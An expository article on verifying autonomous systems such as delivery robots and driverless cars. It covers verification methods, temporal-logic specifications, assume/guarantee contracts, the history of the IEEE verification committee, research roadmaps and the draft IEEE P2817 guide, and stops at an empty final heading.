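# Verification of Autonomous Systems as a Research Field, and Its Relation to Ethics Standards

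## What it means to verify a machine that makes its own decisions

Verifying an autonomous system means producing evidence that a machine which makes its own decisions meets its requirements. Such machines include driverless cars, drones, underwater vehicles, care robots and robots that inspect nuclear plants. Engineers have long verified ordinary software and hardware, but the usual methods work best when someone can specify in advance what the machine will do in each situation. Nobody can do that for a machine that chooses its own actions in a changing world. Researchers in robotics, computer science and neighbouring fields have formed a specialism around this problem, with a technical committee in the Robotics and Automation Society of the IEEE, an international association of engineers. Their work is related to the writing of ethics standards, which cover the ethical design or behaviour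 of such machines.

At its founding meeting in April 2014, the Verification of Autonomous Systems Working Group, from which the committee grew, discussed a robot that fetches a gallon of milk from the shop. The user states the explicit task, which is to fetch the milk. Crossing the street is an implicit task that the user doesn't state, and whether the designers included it in the specification may depend on the route. The robot also has a duty not to run people over, which no user would think to mention but which applies at all times. The group expected designers to identify this duty at the start, when they check whether the requirements are the right ones.

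### Autonomous and automated systems

Researchers have no agreed definition of autonomy. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) sets out the consensus of the committee's roadmap group. In this view, people tell an autonomous system what to achieve, and the system decides for itself how to do it, with little human intervention, in complex surroundings that nobody can fully predict.

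Autonomous systems differ from automated ones in how predictable their surroundings are. A robot in an assembly plant may work without an operator, and even intelligently, but its surroundings are so strictly controlled that engineers can predict everything it will do, including its decisions. Leahy and colleagues therefore call it automated. The same robot running the same software in a family kitchen would pose a different verification problem.

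The field's own volunteer-written *Glossary* defines "automated" more narrowly, as describing a robot that makes no decisions and runs a fixed sequence whatever its sensors pick up. A welding arm that adjusts to the position of each part would not be automated by that definition, but it would be by the roadmap group's. The roadmap group's distinction is more useful for verification, because evidence becomes hard to obtain when the surroundings are unpredictable, while a decision in a fully controlled setting adds little difficulty.

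Autonomy also differs from intelligence, since quite simple machines can behave in complicated ways once they interact with their surroundings. It comes in degrees, and *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) uses a scale from no autonomy to full autonomy, adapted from the one for road vehicles. Under "conditional" autonomy, the operator may look away but must step in on request. Under "high" autonomy, the operator may leave the system alone, but only in some circumstances, such as within a certain area. The paper separates the level of autonomy from its scope, meaning how much the machine does for itself. A vacuum cleaner that only finds its way round a room has a smaller scope than one that also picks a convenient time to clean. Designers often limit the scope to reach a higher level, so that the machine can handle the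 remaining tasks alone.

### Verification, validation and certification

Verification confirms that a system meets its stated requirements. The definition in the international standard ISO 9000, which the *Glossary* reproduces, requires "objective evidence" for this confirmation. Validation checks that the requirements and the resulting system meet people's needs. The *Glossary* takes a shorthand from a systems engineering standard: verification shows that engineers built the system right, and validation shows that they built the right system. If the designers of the milk robot forgot about streets, the robot could pass verification by meeting every written requirement and still fail at the first kerb. Validation should have found that gap in the requirements.

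Definitions of verification and validation vary. A glossary from the University of York defines validation as evaluating the correctness of a specification, which covers the check on paper but not the trial of the finished machine with its users. In *Verification of Autonomous Systems*, the technical committee's description of itself, Araiza-Illan, Fisher and colleagues (2022) define verification as providing evidence that some system S matches its requirements R. They add that the distinction between verification and validation is blurred, and that the committee takes an inclusive approach to both. They also count writing requirements that capture the desired behaviour correctly and completely as part of the field. This is sensible for autonomous systems, where much of the difficulty lies in R. Not all of the committee's papers are this inclusive. Leahy and colleagues restrict theirs to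 verification and set aside validation and certification as important but separate.

Certification is a decision by an independent body that a system complies with the applicable rules. Fisher and colleagues stress that this assessment is legal and not scientific. Regulators refer to standards, documents in which a panel of experts usually gives guidance on how to prove compliance. Verification supplies evidence for the certification decision but cannot replace it. A machine can have strong evidence and still lack a certificate, for instance because no authority has yet written rules for that kind of machine.

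### From requirement to evidence

Verification starts from a requirement, a statement of what the system must or must not do. "Do not run people over" is a requirement, but no tool can check it until engineers turn it into a specification, a requirement precise enough to check and often written in logical notation. Leahy and colleagues offer "if you see a pedestrian, stop at least ten feet away" as the sort of rule people have in mind. Even this short rule involves how the machine perceives a pedestrian in its sensor signals, what it decides once it has recognised one, and how it carries out the stop. Engineers describe each of these parts in different terms, and a result about one part does not automatically apply to the whole machine.

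Engineers usually build a model next, a simplified description of the system or its surroundings on which they can run checks. A model of the milk robot might include only whether a person is ahead, whether the robot is moving and its stopping distance. The model has to include whatever matters to the requirement. If wet leaves lengthen the stopping distance and the model omits them, even a faultless check will give the wrong answer about the robot.

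Then comes the choice of method. Araiza-Illan and colleagues list five common ones:

- Proof: engineers describe the behaviour of the system in logic and derive the requirement from that description. In theorem proving, a computer checks each step.
- Model checking: a program automatically searches every possible execution of a model for a violation of the specification.
- Runtime verification: a monitor checks the specification against the system while it operates.
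- Software testing: engineers check the requirement on some of the system's possible executions.
- Simulation-based testing: engineers do the same in a simulation of the real surroundings, which is particularly useful where a trial could hurt somebody.

Araiza-Illan and colleagues classify proof, model checking and runtime verification as formal verification, because they are based on mathematical logic, and the two kinds of testing as empirical. Proof and model checking can cover every behaviour, though normally only of a description of the machine. Testing can use the machine itself but covers only a sample of what might happen. A runtime monitor observes the real machine in the real world, one run at a time, and reports a violation only once it becomes observable.

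Verification produces evidence, such as a proof, a search that found no violation or a set of test results. A failed check is also evidence, but its cause is not always obvious. The milk robot may have a fault, the specification may have left something out, or the model of the street may be wrong. The 2014 working group's list of open research problems includes how to tell a wrong specification from a wrong model of the environment.

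It also named a "core problem", which is how much evidence is enough to call something verified. A few test runs are not enough unless someone can prove that they cover the whole range of relevant situations, and nobody had a principled way to decide how large a sample must be. Regulators have thresholds, but the group considered the foundations of those thresholds "murky at best". Its members also admitted that they did not know why the existing processes work, which made it hard to design new ones for machines that the existing ones cannot handle.

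### Guarantees that depend on assumptions

Every verification method relies on some assumptions. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck et al., 2026), a report that grew out of a research workshop, describes the assume/guarantee style as a fundamental pattern in specifications. In this style, engineers assume that certain properties hold and, on that basis, guarantee that others will hold after the system has run.

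*ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned components (parts whose behaviour comes from training, usually neural networks), defines a contract as a pair (A, G), where A is the assumption and G the guarantee, both written in a logic that can describe how events unfold over time. A run of the system satisfies the contract when the implication A ⇒ G ("if A then G") is true of that run. The implication is false only when A holds and G does not, so a run in which A fails satisfies the contract whatever the machine does.

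Suppose the makers of the milk robot guarantee that it will stop before touching anyone, assuming its camera has a clear view of each person for at least two seconds. If a child runs out from behind a parked van and the robot hits her, the robot has still satisfied this contract, because the assumption was false. *ScenicProver* defines the probability that a run satisfies a contract in a way that counts runs where the assumption fails as successes. A score of 99 per cent therefore means little unless the reader also knows how often the assumption holds.

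Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, write down how a result about a model carries over to a machine in the street:

(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

The sign ⊨ means "satisfies". Here m is the model, and x stands for the materials used at design time, such as training data. The real machine is w, its operating environment is e, and u stands for all four together. Ĝ is the guarantee that engineers established about the model, and G is the guarantee that matters to people on the pavement. If the model and its materials satisfy Ĝ, and the assumption A correctly links them to the real machine and its environment, then the real machine satisfies G. Without A, the formula doesn't support any conclusion about the real machine.

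Researchers state some of these assumptions more often than others. Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on cyber-physical systems (physical equipment controlled by software) published between 2014 and 2024. Of the labels they attached to the assumptions, 53.8 per cent concerned modelling and only 8.5 per cent concerned sensing and perception. The true imbalance may be smaller because, as the survey acknowledges, some papers include perception in a general model. But the gap matters because a robot that must avoid people depends heavily on detecting them, and nobody can test an assumption that hasn't been written down.

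In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Dennis uses a simple cruise control to show the benefits and possible drawbacks of making assumptions. The system receives four yes-or-no facts: whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car is at the speed limit, whether the driver is braking and whether the driver is accelerating. With no assumptions, the model checker must try all sixteen combinations each time the car acts, in every possible sequence. This search covered 4,906 states and took a little over 32 minutes. When Dennis assumed that drivers never press both pedals at once and accelerate only when it is safe, the search covered 1,677 states and took just over eight minutes.

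The original program could override a driver who tried to accelerate when it was unsafe. When Dennis and colleagues removed that protection, the program no longer met its specification in the model without assumptions, but still met it in the model with them. They ran the altered program in a motorway simulation where the driver could accelerate at any time, and a runtime monitor flagged the broken assumption. The formal result was correct, but it applied only to drivers who behaved as the model assumed.

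### The operational design domain

For road vehicles, many of these assumptions are part of the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work, such as road type, weather and time of day. The automotive definition that Leahy and colleagues cite also covers geography and whether particular traffic or road features are present. A milk robot's domain might be dry pavements in one district, in daylight, with signals at every crossing. Evidence about the robot would hold only for that domain, so using it on a snowy evening would require separate evidence.

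Regulators have taken up the idea of an operational design domain. The UN adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous vehicles on 24 June 2026, and they take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The draft required manufacturers to describe the operational design domain of their driving system, as the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explained in March.

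Most autonomous systems in use today work within such limits. Farrell and colleagues observe that these systems have bounded surroundings, few kinds of contact with people or simplified functions. They regard such limits as often deliberate and appropriate, since they can make deployment safe and certifiable. One of their examples is a solar farm maintenance robot that works behind a fence. Household robots, by contrast, must cope with adults, children and pets. Lanes, signs and traffic codes provide a ready vocabulary for describing a vehicle's domain, but nobody has catalogued the variation among homes to the same extent. The 2014 working group set out to study cases where it is impractical to constrain the surroundings enough to make the problem tractable, but twelve years later most deployed systems operate in constrained surroundings.

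### Uncertainty about what nobody foresaw

Leahy and colleagues trace the special difficulty of verifying autonomous systems to two sources, uncertainty and context.

Designers can manage some uncertainty by modelling it. If they know that pedestrians sometimes step out without looking, they can put that event into the model with a probability attached. Uncertainty due to limited knowledge is a more serious problem, above all "unknown unknowns", the situations that nobody anticipated or understood at design time and that designers therefore cannot model. Such situations are more likely when a machine works somewhere other than the place it was designed for, or when the place changes over time. The machine can also cause them itself. If milk robots became common, people might learn that the robots always stop, and begin walking out in front of them.

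Engineers usually treat rare combinations of conditions as corner cases, to list and handle one by one. The 2014 working group doubted that this approach would work for autonomous systems, and described such a system as "one massive corner case". A narrow operational design domain reduces the problem but does not eliminate it, since unforeseen events can happen even on dry pavement in daylight. Farrell and colleagues add that a change in the surroundings can invalidate verification results that were originally sound. The requirements may also need review as laws, social attitudes and experience with the machine change.

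When something goes wrong, the robot may have left the conditions it was designed for, or it may still be within them but have an internal model that describes them badly. Leahy and colleagues call for methods that can tell these cases apart. Even with such methods, somebody would still have to define correct behaviour in situations that no requirement covers, which they count as a separate challenge.

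### Context: duties that depend on the situation

People have always expected computer systems to be legal and ethical. Engineers traditionally treated this as a non-functional requirement, a quality of the system as a whole, and handled it during design, outside the verification process. This works as long as the designers make all the decisions that matter. When the machine makes some of them, whether it meets its legal, social and ethical duties depends on what it decides in operation, so verification has to cover those decisions.

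On an ordinary trip, the milk robot would have to pay, wait its turn in the queue, and perhaps give way to somebody with a walking frame even when it has the right to go first. Such duties are separate from the task of fetching milk, and the right action depends on who is present and what they are doing. Leahy and colleagues propose to translate these duties into functional requirements, meaning statements about what the system does in given circumstances, which the usual methods can then check. They also want to widen the notion of the environment to include legal, ethical and social factors, and they call this wider notion the context. In their example of a healthcare robot, checking that it has correctly recognised the need for treatment is a different kind of problem from checking how it should explain the treatment to the patient and whether it should bring in somebody else to help.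 Techniques built for physical surroundings may not suit the second problem.

In some contexts, the reason for an action also matters. Fisher and colleagues compare a car that breaks the speed limit because it has a wrong belief about the limit with one that speeds because it believes this is the only way to avoid an accident. The law does not necessarily accept the second reason. According to their 2020 account, drivers in Germany could not exceed the limit even in a life-threatening situation. Both cars may leave the same record of speed and position, so to tell the cases apart, a verifier has to examine the beliefs and goals the software acted on as well as the car's movement.

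## How the research community formed and what it works on

The Verification of Autonomous Systems Working Group, the source of the milk robot example, first met on 16 and 17 April 2014 at the US Naval Research Laboratory. A machine and its surroundings can combine in far more ways than anyone can examine one by one, and the group originally wanted only to find out whether a mathematical representation would ease this problem. Instead, the meeting produced a list of open research challenges. The group concluded in its report that only people from several disciplines, working together, could deal with them.

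### The working group from 2014 to 2018

Many of the challenges concern models and tools:

- choosing how much detail to put into a model of the system and its environment
- building a model suitable for formal analysis from observations of a working robot
- deciding which existing tools suit which parts of the problem, and how to combine them for a large system
- finding the tests that expose faults, and reproducing in the physical world the failures that appear in simulation
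- certifying autonomous systems in the way that society certifies people or animals.

On the last of these, the group considered an approach similar to pilot training, in which a system would earn approval in steps, from general knowledge to specific expertise.

The "core problem" was how much evidence is enough. Besides sample size, the group asked how to set a threshold for evidence that cannot be quantified. Limited time makes the problem harder. The members agreed that verification cannot take years, because the technology changes fast and users will put systems to dangerous new uses. Yet engineers who fix a fault late in testing may have to verify the whole system again, because its parts interact in so many ways.

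The members did not expect developers to solve this on their own. They thought it impractical to require design practices that make verification easier, since developers would put performance first and verify only as much as they had to. They also did not think public confidence was a reliable guide. They reported anecdotally that people who distrusted a robot could start walking around in front of it within minutes of seeing it work safely in a constrained setting.

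The Verification of Autonomous Systems Working Group met again on 22 and 23 June 2015 at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to review progress. Its published agenda includes certification, test facilities in Europe and the United States, and a discussion of how verifying a vehicle differs from verifying its autonomy. In a book chapter on verification challenges, Redfield and Seto (2017) credited the group with helping to define the terminology.

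The organisers then held workshops at the large robotics conferences. *Portal:Events*, a page on the community's Verification Body of Knowledge wiki, lists workshops at ICRA in May 2016, IROS in September 2017 and ICRA again in May 2018. Earlier ICRA workshops on verification had dealt only with formal methods. According to the announcement of the 2016 workshop, the organisers deliberately widened the scope, adding panels on human-robot interaction, practical techniques and the translation of users' needs into robot behaviour.

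The 2018 workshop opened with a session on industrial perspectives, which included a discussion of the difference between what companies need and what researchers can offer. In the final session, according to Robotistry's *ICRA 2018 Workshop on Verification of Autonomous Systems*, participants were to sort the challenges from earlier meetings by whether researchers had made progress, expected some soon, or still had most of the work to do. They were also to discuss where to record that progress, whether in standards, journals or shared repositories.

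A second NIST meeting followed in November 2018 to assemble the available tools into one coherent process and see what was missing and at which stage of development each tool belonged. According to Robotistry, the meeting led to the wiki and a conceptual model of verification processes. The wiki now holds the *Glossary* and introductory primers for groups such as robot developers and certification agencies. The idea of a conceptual model later appeared in the scope of the draft IEEE guide.

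### The technical committee since 2019

The IEEE Robotics and Automation Society approved the technical committee in July 2019. The committee's founders saw the research as fragmented and poorly publicised. Its website lists four aims: to connect researchers with practitioners, to publicise work in the field, to produce a roadmap of existing and future research, and to promote workshops and conferences. The founders hoped the roadmap would influence funding bodies.

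A few months later, slides by Signe Redfield, a researcher at the Naval Research Laboratory, reported that verification specialists had a known process for security, but designers of autonomous systems usually ranked security well below whether the system works (Redfield, 2019). Existing verification tools did not typically address that second question. This mismatch helps to explain why such a committee seemed necessary. Redfield had been the main contact for the 2018 workshop and now chairs the group writing the IEEE guide.

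The pandemic interrupted the committee's planned workshops, so it began holding online seminars in May 2020. According to the committee's website, it had held 24 seminars with 43 invited talks by 2023, with audiences of about 20 to 80. Speakers covered subjects including runtime monitoring, neural network controllers, autonomous driving and robot competitions. The committee held workshops again at ICRA in 2022 and IROS in 2023, and its website also lists two in 2024 on ethical and responsible robotics.

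Membership grew from 200 in December 2020 to 450 in September 2021, then more slowly to 544 in September 2022. The latest figure is about four years old. The figures count registrations, which people needed to receive seminar invitations, so they probably overstate how many members take an active part. The website lists no events after 2024, although the committee has remained active since then through a new conference.

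The committee's website lists three co-chairs, who come from the University of the West of Scotland, Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Renault's software business.

### Neighbouring communities and two events called ERAS

Two workshop series for this research have developed alongside the committee. Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems (FMAS) belongs to the formal methods community, whose members use mathematical logic to specify and verify software. Agents and Robots for reliable Engineered Autonomy (AREA) attracts researchers who build software agents and the reasoning components of robots. Its sixth workshop, AREA 2026, invited papers on agent architectures, fault tolerance and coordination as well as verification.

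Farrell and colleagues observe that FMAS often lacks the detailed, industrial-scale use cases that appear at AREA, while people at AREA tend not to know what current formal methods can do. The organisers of both series therefore held a joint workshop, Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems, at the Lorentz Center in the Netherlands from 10 to 14 June 2024. Thirty people attended, and the workshop report is dated 25 June 2026.

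The IEEE conference of the same name is a separate event. Leahy, a co-chair of the committee, organised the first one in Worcester, Massachusetts, on 29 and 30 May 2025. The *Foreword to the Proceedings of the 2025 IEEE International Conference* lists three supporting committees of the Robotics and Automation Society, which deal with verification, software engineering, and performance evaluation and benchmarking. In a Worcester Polytechnic Institute article, Leahy contrasts the conference with larger ones, where the subject might get only a session or two. The second conference took place in Zagreb in May 2026.

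Even within this small community, researchers define the subject differently. CPS-VO's *Call for Contributions for the 1st International Conference* uses "autonomous systems" for systems that make their own decisions and can take their own actions. Leahy and the rest of the committee's roadmap group also require unpredictable surroundings, so some factory robots that they call automated could count as autonomous under the call's definition.

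### What the published research covers

The best recent count of research in the field comes from Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots*. They searched the ACM Digital Library, IEEE Xplore and Google Scholar for papers from 2007 to 2024 that applied formal methods to robots with some degree of autonomy that could move on land, in water, in the air or in space. The search returned 20,764 results.

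After removing duplicates, the team used software to filter out papers whose titles, abstracts and keywords lacked a term for a formal method, for autonomy or for a type of machine. That left 428 papers. They then screened these by hand, first from the abstracts and later from the full text, and kept 181.

| Approach | What it involves | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Model checking | Searching every behaviour of a model for a violation | 130 |
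| Runtime verification | Checking the system while it operates | 24 |
| Theorem proving | Deriving a property by logical steps | 18 |
| Plan synthesis | Generating a plan that satisfies a specification | 17 |
| Control synthesis | Generating a controller that satisfies a specification | 15 |
| Specification alone | Writing the requirement formally and checking it, if at all, by other means | 6 |
| Combination | Using two or more formal approaches | 31 |

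The categories overlap, so the counts add up to more than 181. Model checking appears in 72 per cent of the papers, including most of the 117 that represent the system as a set of states with transitions between them. Only 12 papers use differential equations, the usual mathematics for continuous motion. The literature therefore covers a robot's discrete decisions much more than the physics of carrying them out.

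Runtime verification was rare at first but increased substantially from 2013. Azaiez and colleagues suggest that the technology needed time to mature and became more valuable as robots moved into harder environments. Combined approaches make up 17 per cent of the papers, compared with 13 per cent in a 2019 survey that covered the literature up to 2018. The two surveys used different search methods, so the difference may not reflect a real trend.

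Thirty-one papers deal with robots that have at least one learned component. (The number of papers that combine methods is also 31, by coincidence.) Publication on this subject has risen since 2018, but the highest yearly count in the sample is only six papers, in 2024. That is very few, given how many robots now rely on neural networks to perceive their surroundings.

The selection method limits what we can conclude from these numbers. Azaiez and colleagues searched for model checking, runtime verification and theorem proving by name, which they acknowledge may have inflated the counts for those methods relative to others. They also left out Scopus and Springer Link because neither had the search and export features they needed. Springer publishes the proceedings of several leading formal methods conferences, and those papers could enter the sample only through Google Scholar, where the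 export tool stopped at 999 results. This may partly explain why robotics and autonomous systems venues dominate the sample.

The survey also covers only formal methods, so it would exclude a team that verified a robot entirely by simulation and field trials. The 72 per cent therefore shows a preference among formal methods researchers, not how robot makers usually verify their products.

### The committee's research agenda

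In 2024 the committee's roadmap group published the roadmap its founders had promised. The nine authors included researchers from universities, Thales, Renault, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the Naval Research Laboratory. Leahy and colleagues sort their recommendations into five areas.

The first is requirements. People expect human decision-makers to act reasonably, but writing down what "reasonable" means for a machine is very hard. The group wants processes and standards for specifying ethical, legal and social expectations, with a more unified approach than the separate efforts so far. It also wants better ways to break down broad safety targets. Suppose a car must have fewer than one accident per million hours on major highways in daylight. Checking this directly would mean running unverified cars for a very long time. Engineers of conventional systems instead work out how reliable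 each sensor, actuator and controller has to be, then verify each one. The group argues that this approach will have to change for machines that interpret their surroundings and plan in new ways.

Under "semantics", it calls for better ways to combine results about perception, decision and movement into a claim about the whole machine.

Another topic is the operating envelope, the range of conditions in which the machine can work properly. A monitor might detect that a car's brakes no longer slow it as quickly as they should, but it can't determine whether the car should brake earlier, avoid hazardous conditions or stop altogether. Researchers have done less work on specifying such fallback behaviour. The group also proposes extending the idea of an operational design domain beyond roads, for instance to homes. Its most ambitious suggestion is a machine that tracks its own verification, detects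 when changes have weakened it and runs new tests or simulations to update it, although the part of the machine that does this would also need to be verified.

The fourth area is new verification techniques. Autonomous systems contain software that plans, schedules, and diagnoses faults, often using an internal model of the machine and its environment. Verifiers have to check these models as well as the code. Software engineers can measure how much of a program their tests cover, but they need an equivalent measure for models.

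Finally, the group wants verifiers to present the same argument and evidence in different forms for different audiences. Today a developer typically builds one assurance case for a system, but a regulator, an insurer, a user and a bystander need different information. Other autonomous systems may soon need it too, to decide whether to interact with a machine.

Leahy and colleagues list these recommendations in the order in which they expect usable solutions, but give no dates because they think progress will vary too much between industries. This is reasonable, but it makes it hard to hold anyone to the agenda, since there is no schedule to measure progress against.

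### The 2026 roadmap

The report of the Lorentz Center workshop includes dates. Participants split into three groups, and each group filled in a blank roadmap by saying what the future should look like, how to get there and which milestones matter. Farrell and colleagues merged the answers and added a list of possible deliverables, which they describe as a starting point.

| Period | Deliverables |
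|---|---|
| Within 10 years | Curated benchmark case studies; standard terminology; standard scoring rubrics; templates for evidence |
| 10 to 20 years | Languages for component contracts; automatic generation of monitors; reusable patterns for assurance cases; tools that work together |
| More than 20 years | Systems that monitor and verify themselves; broad regulatory acceptance; certified autonomy that combines neural networks with explicit reasoning |

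Both documents call for specifications that cover more than safety, ways to combine results about different components, and machines that can check themselves. This agreement carries less weight than agreement between two unconnected groups would, because Dennis, Fisher and Logan wrote parts of the first document and took part in the workshop behind the second.

Leahy and colleagues set aside certification and treat the verification of AI as a largely separate matter, but the workshop participants included both. The participants gave particular attention to vision systems, because so many robots depend on recognising objects, and discussed how to persuade regulators and the public. Leahy and colleagues describe technical problems, whereas all four of the workshop's deliverables for the next ten years are shared resources that the community could produce with existing methods.

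Standard terminology may still take until 2036, even though definitions already exist. The working group agreed on default definitions at its first meeting in 2014, for its own discussions only, and its successors have kept a public glossary. The obstacle is probably getting several communities to adopt the same words.

About thirty people estimated the roadmap's dates using their own judgement, without a formal forecast. At least one date already looks doubtful for part of the field. The roadmap places broad regulatory acceptance more than twenty years away, yet the UN adopted global rules for fully autonomous vehicles the day before the date on the report. Those rules cover only road vehicles, and acceptance in homes, hospitals or nuclear plants may well take much longer. But regulators in some sectors will evidently make decisions before researchers have finished the tools they consider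 necessary.

### The draft guide, IEEE P2817

The community around the committee has also been putting its knowledge into a draft guide for engineers, IEEE P2817, *Guide for Verification of Autonomous Systems*. An IEEE guide contains advice but no mandatory requirements, so a manufacturer will not be able to claim that a robot "passes" it.

The guide is meant to help users design a verification process that suits their system, needs and resources. An earlier description, IEEE RAS's *IEEE P2817™ Verification Of Autonomous Systems*, lists the planned contents as a conceptual model for developing such processes, advice on integrating their parts, and a survey of techniques and types of tool. This plan closely follows the work of the 2018 NIST meeting, where participants tried to fit the available tools into one process and produced a conceptual model.

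The current scope is more specific. According to IEEE SA's *IEEE Draft Guide for Verification of Autonomous Systems*, the project page of the IEEE's standards body, the guide deals with individual components as well as whole systems. It covers four subjects:

- developing specifications
- verifying the system at every level of abstraction
- integrating verification with fault management and with the components that keep the system safe during operation
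- providing evidence for licensing, certification and assurance.

It also documents challenges alongside good practice, which is sensible in a field where many problems have no accepted solution.

Progress has been slow. Redfield, Mullins and colleagues wrote in *Verification of Autonomous Systems—Guidance for Stakeholders* (June 2026) that after six years the draft was "approaching completion". They expect it to serve various stakeholders at any stage in a system's life. At the end of August 2026 the IEEE still listed it as an active project and had not published it. The project page dates the authorisation to September 2024, but this must refer to a renewed or revised approval, because Redfield had already presented the project to the committee in November 2023.

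Six years is a long time for a guide to a technology that changes this quickly, and the 2014 group had warned that verification processes must not take years. A guide to designing a process should stay useful longer than a list of recommended tools, but this guide's advice on learned components will probably need revision soon after publication.

### A maturing field without shared benchmarks

In twelve years, a meeting at a naval laboratory has led to a recognised committee, an annual conference and a nearly finished guide. Farrell and colleagues add that several established conferences on formal methods and requirements engineering have held special tracks on autonomous systems. By these measures the field has matured as an organised community, but they don't measure whether robots have become easier to verify.

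The field currently lacks shared test problems, or benchmarks, so researchers can't readily compare two methods or show that one has improved. Azaiez and colleagues could count how often researchers use model checking, for example, but that count would not show whether model checking finds more faults than the alternatives. Some benchmarks exist for parts of a system. Researchers who verify neural networks hold a regular competition with common problems, but nothing comparable has become standard for complete autonomous systems.

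The Lorentz Center workshop shows how early this work is. One group of participants scored its case studies from 0 to 5 on ten characteristics, such as risk, the openness of the environment and the complexity of perception. They proposed scoring verification techniques on the same scale, so that an engineer could match a technique to a system. This would help with deciding which tool suits which task, a problem on the 2014 list. But they describe their scores as subjective, and they haven't yet produced the matching scores for the techniques.

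Farrell and colleagues connect the missing benchmarks to a second weakness, the gap between academic research and industrial practice. Some of the problems they identify already have solutions that are well known in universities but that companies do not regularly use. The workshop's membership reflects this gap, as only one of the 31 organisers and participants named in the report lists a company as an affiliation.

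Researchers have been trying to reach industry for years. The 2018 workshop began with industry outreach, and the committee's seminars returned to it in 2022 and 2023. At the Zagreb conference, ERAS 2026's *Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) offered small firms, start-ups and practitioners a free workshop on regulation, security and deployment. Ruchkin's (2026) call for papers for the conference also listed reproducibility and benchmarking. These efforts address the right problems, but it is too early to tell whether companies will change how they work.

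The commercial case for formal verification is also hard to make while nobody can tell a company how much is enough. Farrell and colleagues still ask how many tests are enough, and what good coverage would mean for a machine that may meet untested situations. The draft guide should help companies plan their verification and organise the results. Its published scope does not include a threshold for sufficient evidence, so for now each regulator or developer will have to set its own.

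## Turning expectations, including ethical ones, into requirements that can be checked

People who use a milk-fetching robot expect it to keep a safe distance from pedestrians. No tool can check "a safe distance", so engineers have to choose a number, say 2 metres. They also have to decide when the requirement applies, who counts as a pedestrian, and whether "distance" means the true distance or the one the sensors report. These decisions determine most of what the requirement means, and engineers make them before they write it in formal logic.

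### Temporal logic

Most requirements on robots concern behaviour over time. Temporal logic has operators for this. "Always", written G for "globally", means that a statement is true at every moment of a run. "Eventually", written F for "finally", means that it is true at one moment at least. If d is the distance in metres to the nearest person, the safety requirement and the task become:

G (d ≥ 2)

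F (milk delivered)

Engineers need both formulas because a robot that never leaves its cupboard may satisfy the distance requirement for years, and only the delivery requirement rules this out. A single moment at 1.9 m permanently violates the distance requirement, but no finite run can violate the delivery requirement, because the robot might still make the delivery later. In practice, engineers therefore add a deadline.

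Signal temporal logic can express deadlines and works directly with measured quantities such as distance and speed. For example, F[0,30] (milk delivered) means the robot delivers the milk within 30 minutes of setting off. Engineers can also nest the operators, as in G (alarm → F[0,2] call), which means that whenever an alarm sounds, a call follows within two minutes.

Signal temporal logic can also give each run a robustness score, which measures by how much the run met or missed the requirement. For d ≥ 2, the score at each moment is d − 2. The score for "always" is the lowest of these, because the requirement must hold at every moment, and the score for "eventually" is the highest, because it only has to hold once. Suppose the robot measures distances of 3.1, 2.4 and 2.6 m. The scores at those moments are 1.1, 0.4 and 0.6 m, so the score for "always stay at least 2 m away" is 0.4 m. A reading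 of 1.7 m would make the score −0.3 m, and a negative score means the run violated the requirement.

The score is more informative than a plain pass. If every reading was off by less than 0.4 m, the robot was far enough away at all three moments. But the score covers only those moments, and somebody could have passed at 1.5 m between two readings. When two requirements are joined by "and", the combined score is the lower of their two scores, so a requirement on both distance and speed would compare metres with metres per second unless engineers first put them on a common scale.

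### Structured English

Engineers can avoid writing formulas by hand if they accept a restricted form of English. NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) uses sentences with fixed fields for the circumstances, the component, the timing and the response. An engineer might write:

*In moving mode the robot shall always satisfy distance >= 2*

Here "in moving mode" gives the circumstances, "the robot" is the component, "always" is the timing, and the rest is the response. FRET has a formula pattern for each combination of fields. In simplified form, the formula for this sentence is G (moving → d ≥ 2).

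The fixed fields remove ambiguities that ordinary English allows. "When a person is near, the robot shall stop" could mean that the robot must stop at the moment somebody comes near, or that it must stay still for as long as they remain there, but a formula has to mean one or the other.

Writing the sentence this way also exposes a flaw in the original requirement. No robot could guarantee G (d ≥ 2), because a pedestrian can walk up to a parked robot. Applying the requirement only while the robot is moving helps, but would still prevent it from moving forward in the queue at the shop. The engineers would need a separate rule for very low speeds.

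Farrell and colleagues describe a larger use of FRET, for a spacecraft that grasps debris with a robotic arm. They wrote 20 requirements on matters such as collision avoidance, the point of contact and the force applied. They checked the requirements by proof and with monitors on the running system. The monitors detected faults that the researchers had introduced on purpose. Physical tests also showed that some requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation conflicted with the limits of the hardware.

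### Breaking down a broad target

To check a broad target such as "fewer than one accident per million hours", engineers divide it among the car's parts. They might allow the sensors fewer than 0.5 dangerous failures per million hours, the planner 0.3 and the brakes 0.2. If each part stays within its allowance, and every accident results from one of these failures, the car meets its target.

That second condition can easily be false. A planner may meet its specification and still choose a bad manoeuvre in a situation that nobody considered. Backup equipment can also provide less protection than expected. If two sensors each miss one pedestrian in a thousand, and their misses are independent, both will miss only one pedestrian in a million. Fog that impairs both sensors could bring the figure back to one in a thousand.

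The same problem arises with duties that don't involve probabilities. Suppose the milk robot travels at 2 m per second, and its engineers set three duties:

- the sensors report anybody within 4 m
- the sensors and planner together take at most half a second to order a stop
- the brakes then stop the robot within 1 m.

The robot covers 1 m before it starts braking and 1 m while braking, so it stops 2 m from the person. The engineers can test each requirement separately, and the arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the person stands still. With steady braking, the whole stop takes 1.5 seconds, and somebody walking towards the robot at 1.5 m per second covers 2.25 m in that time. They would collide even though every part had met its requirement. To keep the 2 m margin, the sensors would have to detect people from 6.25 m away.

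Leahy and colleagues therefore call for research on how to verify that such breakdowns are correct and complete. A model checker could find the flaw in this breakdown only if its model included walking pedestrians.

### Rules with "unless" clauses

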